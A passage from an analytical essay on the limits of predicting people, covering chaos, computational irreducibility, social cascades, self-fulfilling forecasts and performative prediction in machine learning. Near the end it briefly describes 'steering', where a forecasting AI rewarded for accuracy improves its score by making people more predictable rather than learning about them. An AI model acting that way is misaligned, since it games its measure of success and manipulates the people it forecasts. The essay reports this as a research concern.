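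The retina's response to a flashing light can change from regular to chaotic as the flashes become more frequent. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, the response is chaotic and people report that the light flickers.

Researchers disagree about whether the electrical activity of a healthy brain as a whole is chaotic or merely noisy. During an epileptic seizure it is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about its state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

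AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes from doubling times like these that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second. This doesn't follow from the doubling time alone. Errors in the weather double in roughly a day, yet forecasts are useful for much longer, because the errors start small and must double many times before they matter. If the error in a brain simulation had to grow a billionfold, it would have to double 30 times, which would take 9 to 15 seconds at the rate measured in seizures and less than a third of a second at the rate measured in the guinea pig neurons.

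Predicting what every neuron will do is also much harder than predicting what a person will do. Two copies of a woman's brain might soon differ in the timing of millions of signals, but both would still give the same answer when asked her name. AI Impacts allows that some intermediate scale of the brain, such as the average activity of many neurons, might not be chaotic and could keep smaller-scale noise from affecting behaviour. But if every scale from atoms upwards magnifies uncertainty, a simulation would need more and more detail, and quantum chance could affect what the person does, in which case even an omniscient predictor could give only probabilities.

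Heninger and Johnson think that evolution would probably have removed chaos from the brain if it had no use. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis that suggests chaos may help the brain estimate probabilities. If so, some unpredictability may be part of how people think, but it could still be limited to close decisions, where a small influence changes the choice.

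### When there is no shortcut

Even in a world without chance, a forecaster that knows the starting state and the rules exactly might not be able to work out the answer in time.

Wolfram's favourite illustrations are simple programs that start with a row of black and white cells and use each row to work out the next. In one of them, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the row before. If the first row has a single black cell, anyone can find the colour of any cell in the millionth row by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, without working out the earlier rows. Another program, rule 30, is only slightly more complicated to state. It checks whether the left neighbour was black, and whether at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The cell turns black if exactly one of these is true. Much of the resulting pattern looks random, and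 Wolfram thinks the only general way to find the millionth row is to compute all the rows before it.

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that computational irreducibility is common in nature. He holds that most complicated processes are equally sophisticated as computations, so neither a human nor an AI can reliably find their outcomes without working through the steps. This principle is a hypothesis, although mathematicians have proved that some problems cannot be solved in fewer than a certain number of steps. Wolfram adds that every irreducible process has "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take much less work to predict. On his view, science consists largely of finding these pockets, and AI may help to find more. Demis Hassabis is much more optimistic about how far such shortcuts extend, and conjectures that learning algorithms can model any pattern in nature.

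Wolfram tested a neural network on a program of this kind. He trained it on 32 million examples of patterns 64 cells wide, then had it predict the rest of new patterns from their first part. It did well where the pattern was simple but got only the rough outline where it was complicated, and its mistakes compounded from row to row. This is weak evidence about AI in general. The network had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers, while a row of 64 cells has about 18 billion billion possible colourings. An AI that could write and run code could also run the program instead of guessing.

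Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but a fast computer may still finish them before the process does. How much this helps in predicting people depends on how much detail a simulation of the brain needs. AI Impacts lists estimates of 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations for each second of brain activity if modelling the connections between neurons is enough, and 10⁴³ if the random motion of molecules matters. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, a speed that supercomputers reached in 2022, would run the first kind of simulation at least ten times faster than real time. It would need about 300 million billion years to simulate one second of the second kind. Whether premise 4 is true of people could therefore depend on whether a simulation must include the motion of molecules.

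No computer could run a complete simulation of the world ahead of time, because the simulation would have to include the computer itself. That rules out an AI that predicts everything in full detail, but not one that predicts a particular person or event well.

### What a limited predictor can still do

None of these limits has to be close to what humans can already do. Someone who can judge the pinball's position to within a millimetre can predict one or two bounces, while a machine with atom-scale precision could predict about 11. AI Impacts compares pinball with two other games. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly as children, so a superintelligence could not beat them at it. Chess is hard, and computers now play it much better than the best humans.

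AI Impacts also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because the distant future is too unpredictable to plan for in detail. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts sees some merit in this, but notes that leaders may owe their jobs to other qualities, such as charisma. It also doubts that a superintelligence would have almost no advantage over humans, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

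A capable system may also be able to avoid relying on impossible forecasts. Heninger observes that expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it safely, so it spends little time among the bumpers. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay likewise argued that a superintelligence's plans, if sensible, would not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

One of these readers went further and argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Others replied that a push is useful only to someone who can predict its effect, and that control ends once the pushes stop. AI Impacts adds that controlling a chaotic brain would require correcting its course faster than the errors grew. If those errors came from atoms inside the brain, the corrections would also have to be made at the scale of atoms. Steering also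 doesn't support the claim that an AI could match an omniscient being at prediction, because an AI that forces a coin to land heads has changed what it had to predict.

A better reply for forecasting is that habits and averages can be predictable even when details are not. Nobody could say in advance which of the clonal fish would be fast swimmers, but researchers who had watched a fish for a week could predict a good deal about how it would swim two months later. By then, the differences between the fish had become habits that anyone could record. If chance shapes people in a similar way early in life, an AI could still learn their habits by observing them, without being able to explain where those habits came from.

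Averages can be even easier to predict. If each of a million people has an even chance of doing something, nobody can predict who will do it, but the share who do will typically be within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people can, but they warn that the statistics of more complicated systems can themselves change unpredictably. The million people's average is predictable only because each person chooses independently. When people copy one another, small accidents can add up instead of cancelling out.

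## Outcomes that depend on people influencing one another

Some outcomes depend on who sees, meets or copies whom, as well as on what each person is like. Suppose Ann always stands to applaud at the end of a play, while Ben and Cara each stand only if they can see someone else standing. If Ann sits in the front row, Ben behind her and Cara behind him, all three stand. If Ann sits behind the other two, she stands alone. A forecaster who knew everything about each person except where they sat could not predict which would happen.

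In a larger group, a tiny difference between people can have the same effect. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a hypothetical crowd of 100 people. One will start a riot unprompted, another will join if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots and nobody else joins, even though the two crowds would look almost identical in a survey.

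The complexity objection is strongest in cases like these. They suggest that even complete and accurate information about each person alive would leave many outcomes open.

### Patterns and particular events

Friedrich Hayek thought that the study of such things should aim to predict patterns, the general kind of thing that will happen, rather than particular events. One of his examples in *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964) was the theory of evolution. Nobody can use it to work out which species will exist in a million years, but it rules some things out, and biologists would have to abandon it if horses began giving birth to foals with wings. Hayek acknowledged that theories of this kind are harder to test than a theory of a planet's orbit, but thought that researchers should accept this for the sake of understanding.

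Hayek gave a practical reason for expecting to predict only patterns. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he said that in fields such as economics the aspects of events that people can measure are "necessarily limited". *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on his methodology, finds another obstacle in his work: a model may leave out so much of how the parts fit together that nobody could derive a precise prediction from it even with all the data. The shortage of data threatens premise 2, and the incomplete model threatens premise 3. Both problems limit an AI but not an omniscient predictor.

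According to The Regulatory Review, Sunstein takes a stronger claim from Hayek's 1964 essay, that nobody can predict what a sufficiently complex system will do next. He relies on Hayek's phrase "actual impossibility" and applies the idea to romance, revolutions and fame.

Sunstein cites a study of romantic attraction by the psychologist Samantha Joel and colleagues, who had single people fill in long questionnaires before a series of speed dates. Algorithms could partly predict who tended to like others and who tended to be liked, but not which pairs would be especially drawn to each other. The researchers compared attraction to an earthquake. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein considers two explanations. The questionnaires may have asked the wrong things. If Jane has already fallen for John, Tom and Frank, an algorithm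 that knew what the three men had in common might correctly predict that she will fall for Eric, who is like them. Or attraction may depend on passing circumstances, such as whether Jane smiles at lunch or is too distracted by something that happened that morning, or whether Eric makes a witty remark because of something he read in the paper. Better questionnaires would help only if the first explanation is right, and a study based on questionnaires can't show whether it is.

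Sunstein draws on the economist Timur Kuran, who argued that revolutions are unpredictable by nature. People living under a repressive government hide what they want. Nobody can observe how many others would have to join a protest before a given person did, and these thresholds determined how far Granovetter's riot spread. Nobody knows beforehand who will see whom doing what, either. Sunstein thinks that anonymous surveys and records of internet searches could reveal some of the hidden discontent. But he thinks they can't solve the problem of social interactions, because the data on those "are simply not available in advance".

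### One music market, eight histories

For fame, Sunstein relies on an experiment. A hit song normally has only one history, so nobody can check whether it would have been a hit a second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got round this by building a small music market, known as Music Lab, and running it several times in parallel. (Matthew Salganik later helped to organise the Fragile Families Challenge.)

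The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The researchers used the choices of the group that saw no counts to measure each song's appeal.

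In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the group without counts. But which songs were popular differed from world to world. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. For example, Duncan Watts wrote in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for appeal, came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of downloads, instead of arranged randomly in a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

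A simple model shows how copying can do this. Suppose there are two equally good songs, and each listener downloads one of them, with probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has already been downloaded. The first listener is equally likely to choose either song. The second picks the same song as the first with probability two-thirds, because that song now has a weight of 2 and the other has a weight of 1. After 700 listeners, about as many as in each Music Lab world, either song's share of downloads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the listeners had ignored one another, it would typically have been within two percentage points of 50%.

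Before anyone has chosen, the best forecast of a song's eventual share is 50%, with an R² of 0. After n people have chosen, the best forecast has an R² of

n/(n + 2)

which is already 0.94 after 30 people. So in this model nobody can predict the winner from the songs or from the listeners' habits, but anyone who watches the first few choices can predict the rest quite well.

Real listeners follow the crowd less blindly than this. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed participants inverted download counts, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered. A 2022 reanalysis of the original Music Lab data also found that popularity matched appeal more closely as participants made more choices. The influence of early luck may therefore fade if a market runs long enough.

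### The same experiment with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with AI agents in place of people. They tested 13 language models, each simulating thousands of listeners with different ages, backgrounds and tastes, for 168,480 agents in all. The 48 songs were new, so they could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. As in Music Lab, some agents saw earlier recommendations and others didn't.

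Two groups of agents running on the same model recommended the songs in almost the same proportions without counts, but parallel worlds diverged once counts were shown. Worlds built on models that do not reason step by step before answering were on average more than twice as unpredictable as the human ones. Those built on reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than the human ones, and the models with higher scores on a general test of ability herded less. For all 13 models, when the agents saw the songs in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' appeal did. The comparison with people is rough because the people heard music while the agents read lyrics.

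These agents are useful for testing the complexity objection because they are programs. Hayek remarked that someone could learn little from statistics about a population of computers without seeing the programs running on them. Here a researcher could have the programs, and with a copy of the model, the list of personas and every random number used, could in principle rerun a world and get exactly the same hits. The worlds differed because of small accidents, such as which persona came first, how the titles were shuffled, and which of several likely answers the model happened to give. Interaction turned those accidents into large differences, but the result was still predictable to someone who knew them all.

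### Why some posts spread

Twitter has provided some of the best data on how people copy one another outside the laboratory. For *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues collected tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites. After removing spam, they had 852 million tweets by 51 million users. They trained models on the first three weeks of tweets and used them to predict how many retweets each tweet from the last week would get.

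The models used only facts available before a tweet started to spread. Facts about the content, such as its topic and how often people had retweeted the same link before, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's earlier tweets raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with complete data. Adding further facts made almost no difference, and the user's past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the facts together.

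Martin and colleagues take this plateau as a sign that much of the remaining variation is intrinsic randomness. The plateau is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that the other data available to them did little to improve the predictions. In the contest to predict Dutch births, forecasts based on register data also plateaued, but asking people about their plans improved them.

To find out how well a perfectly informed forecaster could do, the researchers simulated Twitter with an artificial network of seven million users. Each post started with one user, and each user who shared it passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. The researchers treated a post's quality as its infectiousness, the average number of further people each person passed it to. They simulated eight billion cascades (the chains of sharing that start from a single post) to measure how much the outcome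 varied when the starting user and the infectiousness were the same.

If all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched the real data, a forecaster who knew the infectiousness and the starting user could reach an R² of 0.93. If infectiousness averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% from post to post, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew every post's exact infectiousness.

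A simplified calculation that ignores the network helps explain why. If each person passes a post to R others on average, where R is less than 1, the post reaches 1 + R + R² + … people on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − R). If people pass it on independently of one another, and the number each person passes it to follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events usually do, the standard deviation of the total is √(R/(1 − R)³).

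| Infectiousness (R) | Average number of people reached | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |

The most infectious posts reach the most people, and chance affects their reach the most, so a few of them can account for much of the total error. A forecaster who estimates a post's infectiousness at 0.8 when it is really 0.9 will also predict half the true average reach, even though the estimate is only 11% too low.

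Martin and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by giving the forecaster noisy estimates. With a true infectiousness of 0.3, increasing the typical error in the estimates from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. This drop overstates how much the errors reduce the best achievable accuracy, because every post in the test was equally infectious, and an ideal forecaster who knew this could have ignored the estimates without losing accuracy. But real posts differ in their appeal, and nobody can measure it precisely before people have seen them.

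The researchers conclude that realistic limits are probably close to the 0.48 they achieved. That may be right for forecasters with roughly the same information as a platform. The conclusion is less applicable to an omniscient predictor, because the researchers put the randomness into the simulation themselves. In their model, nothing explains why one follower shares a post and another does not, but on the real Twitter the difference may have a cause, such as one of them being asleep.

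### Is interaction a separate barrier?

Salganik and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from Music Lab, writing that the unpredictability was "inherent to the process" and that no amount of skill or information would remove it. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that knowing the songs and the population's tastes is not enough to predict the hits. Its eight worlds contained similar groups of people, but not the same people arriving in the same order and in the same moods. An omniscient predictor would also know who was about to visit the site and how each visitor would react to the first song they heard.

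The same reply applies to the theatre example. Where people sit is as much a present fact as their willingness to stand, so the example only shows that a list of facts about individuals is incomplete without the relations between them. Even if groups obeyed laws of their own that nobody could derive from facts about their members, the objection would be no stronger, because the omniscient predictor would know those laws too.

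Sunstein's remark about data that do not exist in advance also needs qualifying. In a deterministic world, the causes of next Tuesday's meeting already exist in people's diaries, habits and travel plans, even though nobody can record the meeting itself today.

For an AI, however, interaction makes almost every other difficulty worse. There are far more facts to record, because a thousand people form 499,500 pairs, any of which might meet tomorrow, and just 30 people can arrive at a website in about 10³² different orders. The rule is also harder to learn, because most combinations of people and circumstances never occur twice. And when people copy one another, small errors in a forecast grow. In Granovetter's riot, a mistake about one person can make the forecast wrong about 99.

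Social influence can also magnify real chance. If a quantum event in someone's brain decided an early download, and that download decided which song became a hit, even the omniscient predictor could have given only odds. Social influence therefore limits both predictors if chance enters at the start, but otherwise limits only the AI. We can't tell from the experiments which case holds, because an early download caused by an unrecorded mood would look the same as one caused by real chance.

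An AI can often make up much of the difference by waiting until something has begun to spread. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking", and forecasts made this way do much better than those made beforehand. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter in which the speed of early spread accounted for almost all of the predictability of later popularity. Newer systems still depend on observing early spread. The system in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026), which is meant to help people decide which misinformation to check first, observes each cascade for 30 minutes before predicting its growth.

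Waiting makes prediction easier, though. Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), point out that an early forecast explains which features lead to success, while a forecast that peeks at early results detects which posts are already succeeding. A film studio can predict total sales fairly well after the opening weekend, but by then it has already made the film. An omniscient predictor could have advised the studio before shooting began, at least if chance played little part.

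### What remains predictable

The best reply to the complexity objection is that people often need to predict totals and patterns more than single events. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study of Twitter whose model predicted the size of individual cascades with an R² of only 0.34. But its predictions were right on average, with an R² of about 0.98 between the predicted sizes and the average size that cascades reached.

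Both can be true of a thousand posts that will each reach ten people on average, with a standard deviation of 30, as in the last row of the table. A forecast for any one of them is nearly useless. But if they spread independently, their total reach will be about 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of about 950, or less than 10% of the total. An advertiser paying for all thousand posts may not care which ones do well.

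Music Lab also produced a pattern of the kind Hayek had in mind. Anyone who had seen the first eight worlds could have predicted that downloads in a ninth would be more unequal than among people who chose alone, but not which song would come first. Similarly, *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) presents a model that predicts the shape of an X post's growth over time once its final size is given, but leaves predicting that size to future work.

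Some individual behaviour is also regular enough to predict. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited place 70% of the time. A guess that Jane is in her usual place will therefore be right about 70% of the time, even if the guesser doesn't know whom she is going to meet.

These successes do not extend to events in which everyone belongs to the same cascade. Differences among a thousand unrelated posts average out, but a presidential election or a revolution is a single event, and influence that spreads through a whole country changes the overall result. Forecasters may have to accept less specific predictions for such events. Kuran thought observers could sometimes tell when a revolution was extremely unlikely and when one was at least possible, even if they could not say whether or when it would happen.

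## Forecasts that change what people do

A published forecast can start a cascade, just as news about what other people are doing can. A forecast that a bank will fail may be self-fulfilling if depositors hear it and rush to withdraw their money, causing the failure. A self-defeating forecast makes itself false, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers crowd onto it.

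Premise 5, that the forecast does not alter the outcome, is false in both cases, but only the traffic forecast is wrong. A forecast can change the outcome and still be right if the forecaster allows for the change, so the argument would work with a weaker premise.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that made it invalid, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

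### Allowing for the reaction

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani challenged this view in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper on election forecasts. Polls may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the one behind (an underdog effect). Researchers disagree about how strong these effects are, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

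Suppose that a candidate in a two-way race would get 40% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A bandwagon effect adds 0.3 percentage points for every point of support that a published forecast gives her. If the forecast is p, her actual share is

R(p) = 0.40 + 0.3p

| Announced share | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 52% |
| 52% | 55.6% |
| 55.6% | 56.7% |
| 57.1% | 57.1% |

The announcement that comes true is the one for which p = 0.40 + 0.3p. This gives p = 0.40/0.7, or about 0.571.

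Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one forecast will still be correct after it is announced if the outcome has upper and lower limits and depends continuously on the forecast, without jumps. If R(p) is the vote share a candidate gets when the forecast p is announced, then R(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0, because nobody can get less than 0% of the vote, and it cannot be positive when p is 1, because nobody can get more than 100%. Because R(p) − p is continuous, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, where nobody hears the forecast.

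In the example, the candidate loses with 40% of the vote if the pollster stays silent, but wins with 57.1% if the pollster announces a forecast of 57.1%. A secret forecast of 40% and a public forecast of 57.1% would both be right, so even an omniscient pollster would have to decide whether to publish before knowing which number to give.

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. Suppose that depositors withdraw their money only if they expect most others to do so, and that they all believe the forecaster. Then announcing either a bank run or no bank run would prove correct. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls such people "trackers". In his model, a correct public forecast can exist for a group of trackers even when a correct private one does not.

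He also points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the bandwagon effect in the election were only half as strong as the pollster thought, announcing 57.1% would give the candidate 48.6%, and she would lose. The correct announcement would be 47.1%. An omniscient predictor would know the strength of the effect, but an AI would have to estimate it.

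That uncertainty can change the best forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses a forecaster whose forecasts guide a decision-maker's policy. If the forecaster knows exactly how the decision-maker will react, the best forecast fully accounts for the reaction and is right on average. If not, a somewhat biased forecast can have a smaller expected error. Suppose the pollster thinks the bandwagon effect is 0.3, give or take 0.15. The announcement with the lowest expected squared error is about 54.6%, even though the average result would be 56.4%, because a lower announcement reduces the influence of the uncertain effect.

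### When no announcement comes true

The theorem does not apply if a small change in the forecast can make people's reactions jump. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) argues that this can easily happen in elections, because the predicted winner changes as soon as the forecast crosses 50%.

Suppose that a candidate would get 55% of the vote without a forecast, but 10% of the electorate want to show her some support without electing her. If a forecast puts her above 50%, they vote for someone else and she gets 45%. If it puts her at 50% or below, they vote for her and she gets 55%. Any forecast of her share is therefore wrong. If only 3% of the electorate felt this way, a forecast of 52% would come true.

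Economic forecasts can have a similar problem. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can partly solve this problem by choosing announcements at random. Over many elections like the one above, a pollster could announce 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The candidates would get 55% after the first announcement and 45% after the second, so the average result would be 50%, almost equal to the average forecast. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomised forecasts can be right on average however people react, provided that the outcome stays within fixed limits. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reactions in advance, because it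 can learn from the results of its earlier forecasts. With suitable methods, its average error after n forecasts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Forecasts that are right on average may still not be very useful, though. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than announced if the announcement is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and very slightly more will be right on average, but will have a Brier score of 0.25 and an R² of about 0. Someone who always announced 0% would have a better Brier score, 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

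In the most extreme case, a person always does the opposite of what the forecaster announces. If Dana hears that she will turn left, she turns right, and vice versa. Announcing a probability doesn't help. Suppose she turns right whenever the announced chance of turning left is at least 50%, and left otherwise. The best announcement is then 50%, which scores 0.25, no better than a forecast from someone who knows nothing about her.

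An omniscient predictor would do no better than an AI at telling Dana what she will do, but either could still predict her correctly if she didn't hear the forecast. *Self-Prediction*, an encyclopedia entry, suggests making the forecast in a dungeon or on a distant planet, so that it cannot reach its subject in time. It also points out that a simple machine could defy a forecast just as a person could.

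### Defying a secret forecast

Secrecy fails if Dana can work out the forecast for herself. Scriven used this possibility to argue that some choices are unpredictable even in a deterministic world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dana wants to falsify any forecast of her choice, and nothing prevents her from choosing either option.
2. She knows all the information that the predictor uses, and she has time to work out what it implies about her choice.
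3. Suppose it implies that she will turn left. Dana works this out and turns right, so the forecast is false.
4. The predictor's information therefore implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all.

Scriven wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He did not conclude that determinism is false, since Dana's choice may have a complete explanation that someone could give afterwards. He also applied the argument to God, who in his view can know what people will do only by hiding that knowledge from them or taking away their ability to defy it.

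In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a hidden assumption in the second step. To work out what Dana will do, the predictor has to work out her calculations, while Dana has to reproduce the predictor's. Scriven assumes that both can finish, but the amount of work each has to do depends on how much the other does.

In a simplified version, suppose that the predictor and the defier can each finish only by performing more steps than the other, so they can never both finish. A predictor that can perform 1,000 steps will foresee the choice of a defier who can perform 900, because she will run out of steps before she learns the forecast. A defier who can perform 1,100 will escape, because the predictor will run out first. Perhaps every predictor would fail against some defier, but this doesn't show that there is a single defier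 whom no predictor could foresee, which is the claim Scriven needed.

Lewis and Richardson also considered a defier who could postpone her choice until she had finished calculating, however long that took. If the predictor could do the same, neither would ever stop calculating. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation was possible even in principle.

Their reply makes Scriven's puzzle a question of computing power. If Dana's reasoning is computationally irreducible, the predictor must run through every step of it faster than she does. An AI with enough facts about her and a fast enough computer might manage this. An omniscient predictor would have no difficulty, and Dana could meet Scriven's second condition against it only if she were also omniscient about her own choice.

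### Predictors inside the world

Even someone with no wish to defy a forecast may have reason to doubt it. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, imagined a scientist who could predict a person's choice from the complete state of their brain. If the person heard the prediction and believed it, their brain would no longer be in the state the prediction was based on.

The scientist could look for a prediction that would be correct if the person believed it, as Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster does. But that prediction might be false if the person did not believe it, so rejecting it would not necessarily be a mistake. MacKay concluded that before people decide, there is no prediction of their choice that they would necessarily be wrong to reject, even if a silent onlooker can predict that choice perfectly.

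MacKay's argument has less force when hearing the forecast would not change the choice. If Dana's friends tell her that she will refuse to sell her house for a pound, they will be right whether or not she believes them. In any case, his conclusion is about what the person choosing can be obliged to believe, so it does not rule out an AI or an omniscient being knowing the choice.

A more general limit applies to any predictor that is part of the world it predicts. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that for every such device there is at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly. His example involves a computer in a deterministic universe, which we can suppose has to give its answer at noon:

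1. Take every possible state of the universe at noon in which the computer's answer is "yes".
2. Use the laws of nature to work out what each of these states will have become by one o'clock. Call the resulting set of states H.
3. Ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock.

The question amounts to asking the computer whether it is about to answer "no". If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside H, so that answer is wrong too.

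Neither more time nor writing the correct answer into the program would help. The proof does not rely on chaos or quantum chance. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert argues that the limit would apply even to machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can.

Wolpert says the result proves Laplace wrong "in a limited sense", but he also proves that for any particular question, some possible device could answer it. For instance, a second computer might correctly predict the first one's answer. The theorem gives no reason to think an AI would have trouble predicting a child's grades or next month's weather, unless its own answer affected them.

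Whether the limit applies to an omniscient being depends on whether the being is inside the universe it predicts. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor inside a deterministic universe, who could not predict everything in it, from an observer outside, who could. An outside observer who kept quiet could answer the question that Wolpert's computer cannot. This advantage over any AI is narrow, because if the observer had to announce its answers inside the universe, someone could build a machine that does the opposite of what it predicts.

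Takács makes the stronger claim that a paradox of this kind rules out an omniscient predictor even as an abstract possibility. But the paradox concerns a physical agent that tries to predict itself, and a silent observer outside the universe would not do that.

### Models that change their own data

A forecast can affect people even if it is kept secret from them, because someone else may act on it. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

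In machine learning, a performative model changes the data that its developers will later use to test and retrain it. The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define a model, and D(θ) stands for the pattern of data that appears once the model is in use. A model θ* is a stable point if no other available model has a lower average error on D(θ*). If its developers collected new data and retrained it, they would get the same model back.

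An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a model can reach a stable point. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants. Before the lender uses any forecasts, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second default. Once it sets interest rates by its forecasts, a group's true default rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point its forecast is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

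The lender first forecasts a 70% default rate for the first group, but 75% default. It retrains the model and forecasts 75%, but 76.25% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual default rate both approach 76.7% for the first group and 23.3% for the second. At this stable point, the forecasts match the results.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining will settle down like this if the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved, and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if drivers overreact to traffic forecasts, a forecast of heavy traffic may empty a road, and the next forecast, based on the empty road, may fill it again.

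A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate one. At the lender's stable point, the average Brier score is 0.179. If the lender exaggerates and forecasts 90% for the first group and 10% for the second, the true default rates become 80% and 20%. Both forecasts are then wrong by ten percentage points, but the score improves to 0.170 because the exaggeration has pushed the groups' default rates further apart, making individual borrowers easier to predict.

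Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and contrast it with learning, which means fitting the data as they are. Steering makes it harder to judge how close an AI has come to an omniscient predictor, because the AI may score better by making people more predictable, without learning anything new about them.

Rewarding an AI for accuracy can encourage this. The Brier score normally rewards honest probabilities, but *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* warns that this no longer holds when the forecast influences the outcome. In a follow-up, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine training that ignores this influence. The lender's retraining works this way, because each round treats the latest default rates as given, and it ends with forecasts that match the results.

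People may also change the facts that a model uses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. A family that discovers this may buy more books. If the children don't read them, the number of books will be a worse predictor of how well they do at school.

Past data may not reveal such reactions in advance. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that some borrowers who looked risky under one model might have repaid their loans if another model had led to lower interest rates. Records from the first model do not directly show whether those borrowers would have repaid under the second. An omniscient predictor would know this before anyone used the second model, but an AI might need an experiment in which the lender offered similar borrowers different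 rates.

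## How well AI now forecasts events and simulates individuals

Forecasting contests mostly avoid the problem of forecasts changing the behaviour they predict. If a bot gives a 30% chance that Tesla will deliver a certain number of cars this quarter, Tesla won't build more cars because of the forecast. The contests mainly test whether a system can find the relevant facts and work out an answer from them in time. Until recently, teams of the best human forecasters beat teams of the best bots in every tournament that compared them directly, often by a wide margin.

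### The claim that people are already near the limit

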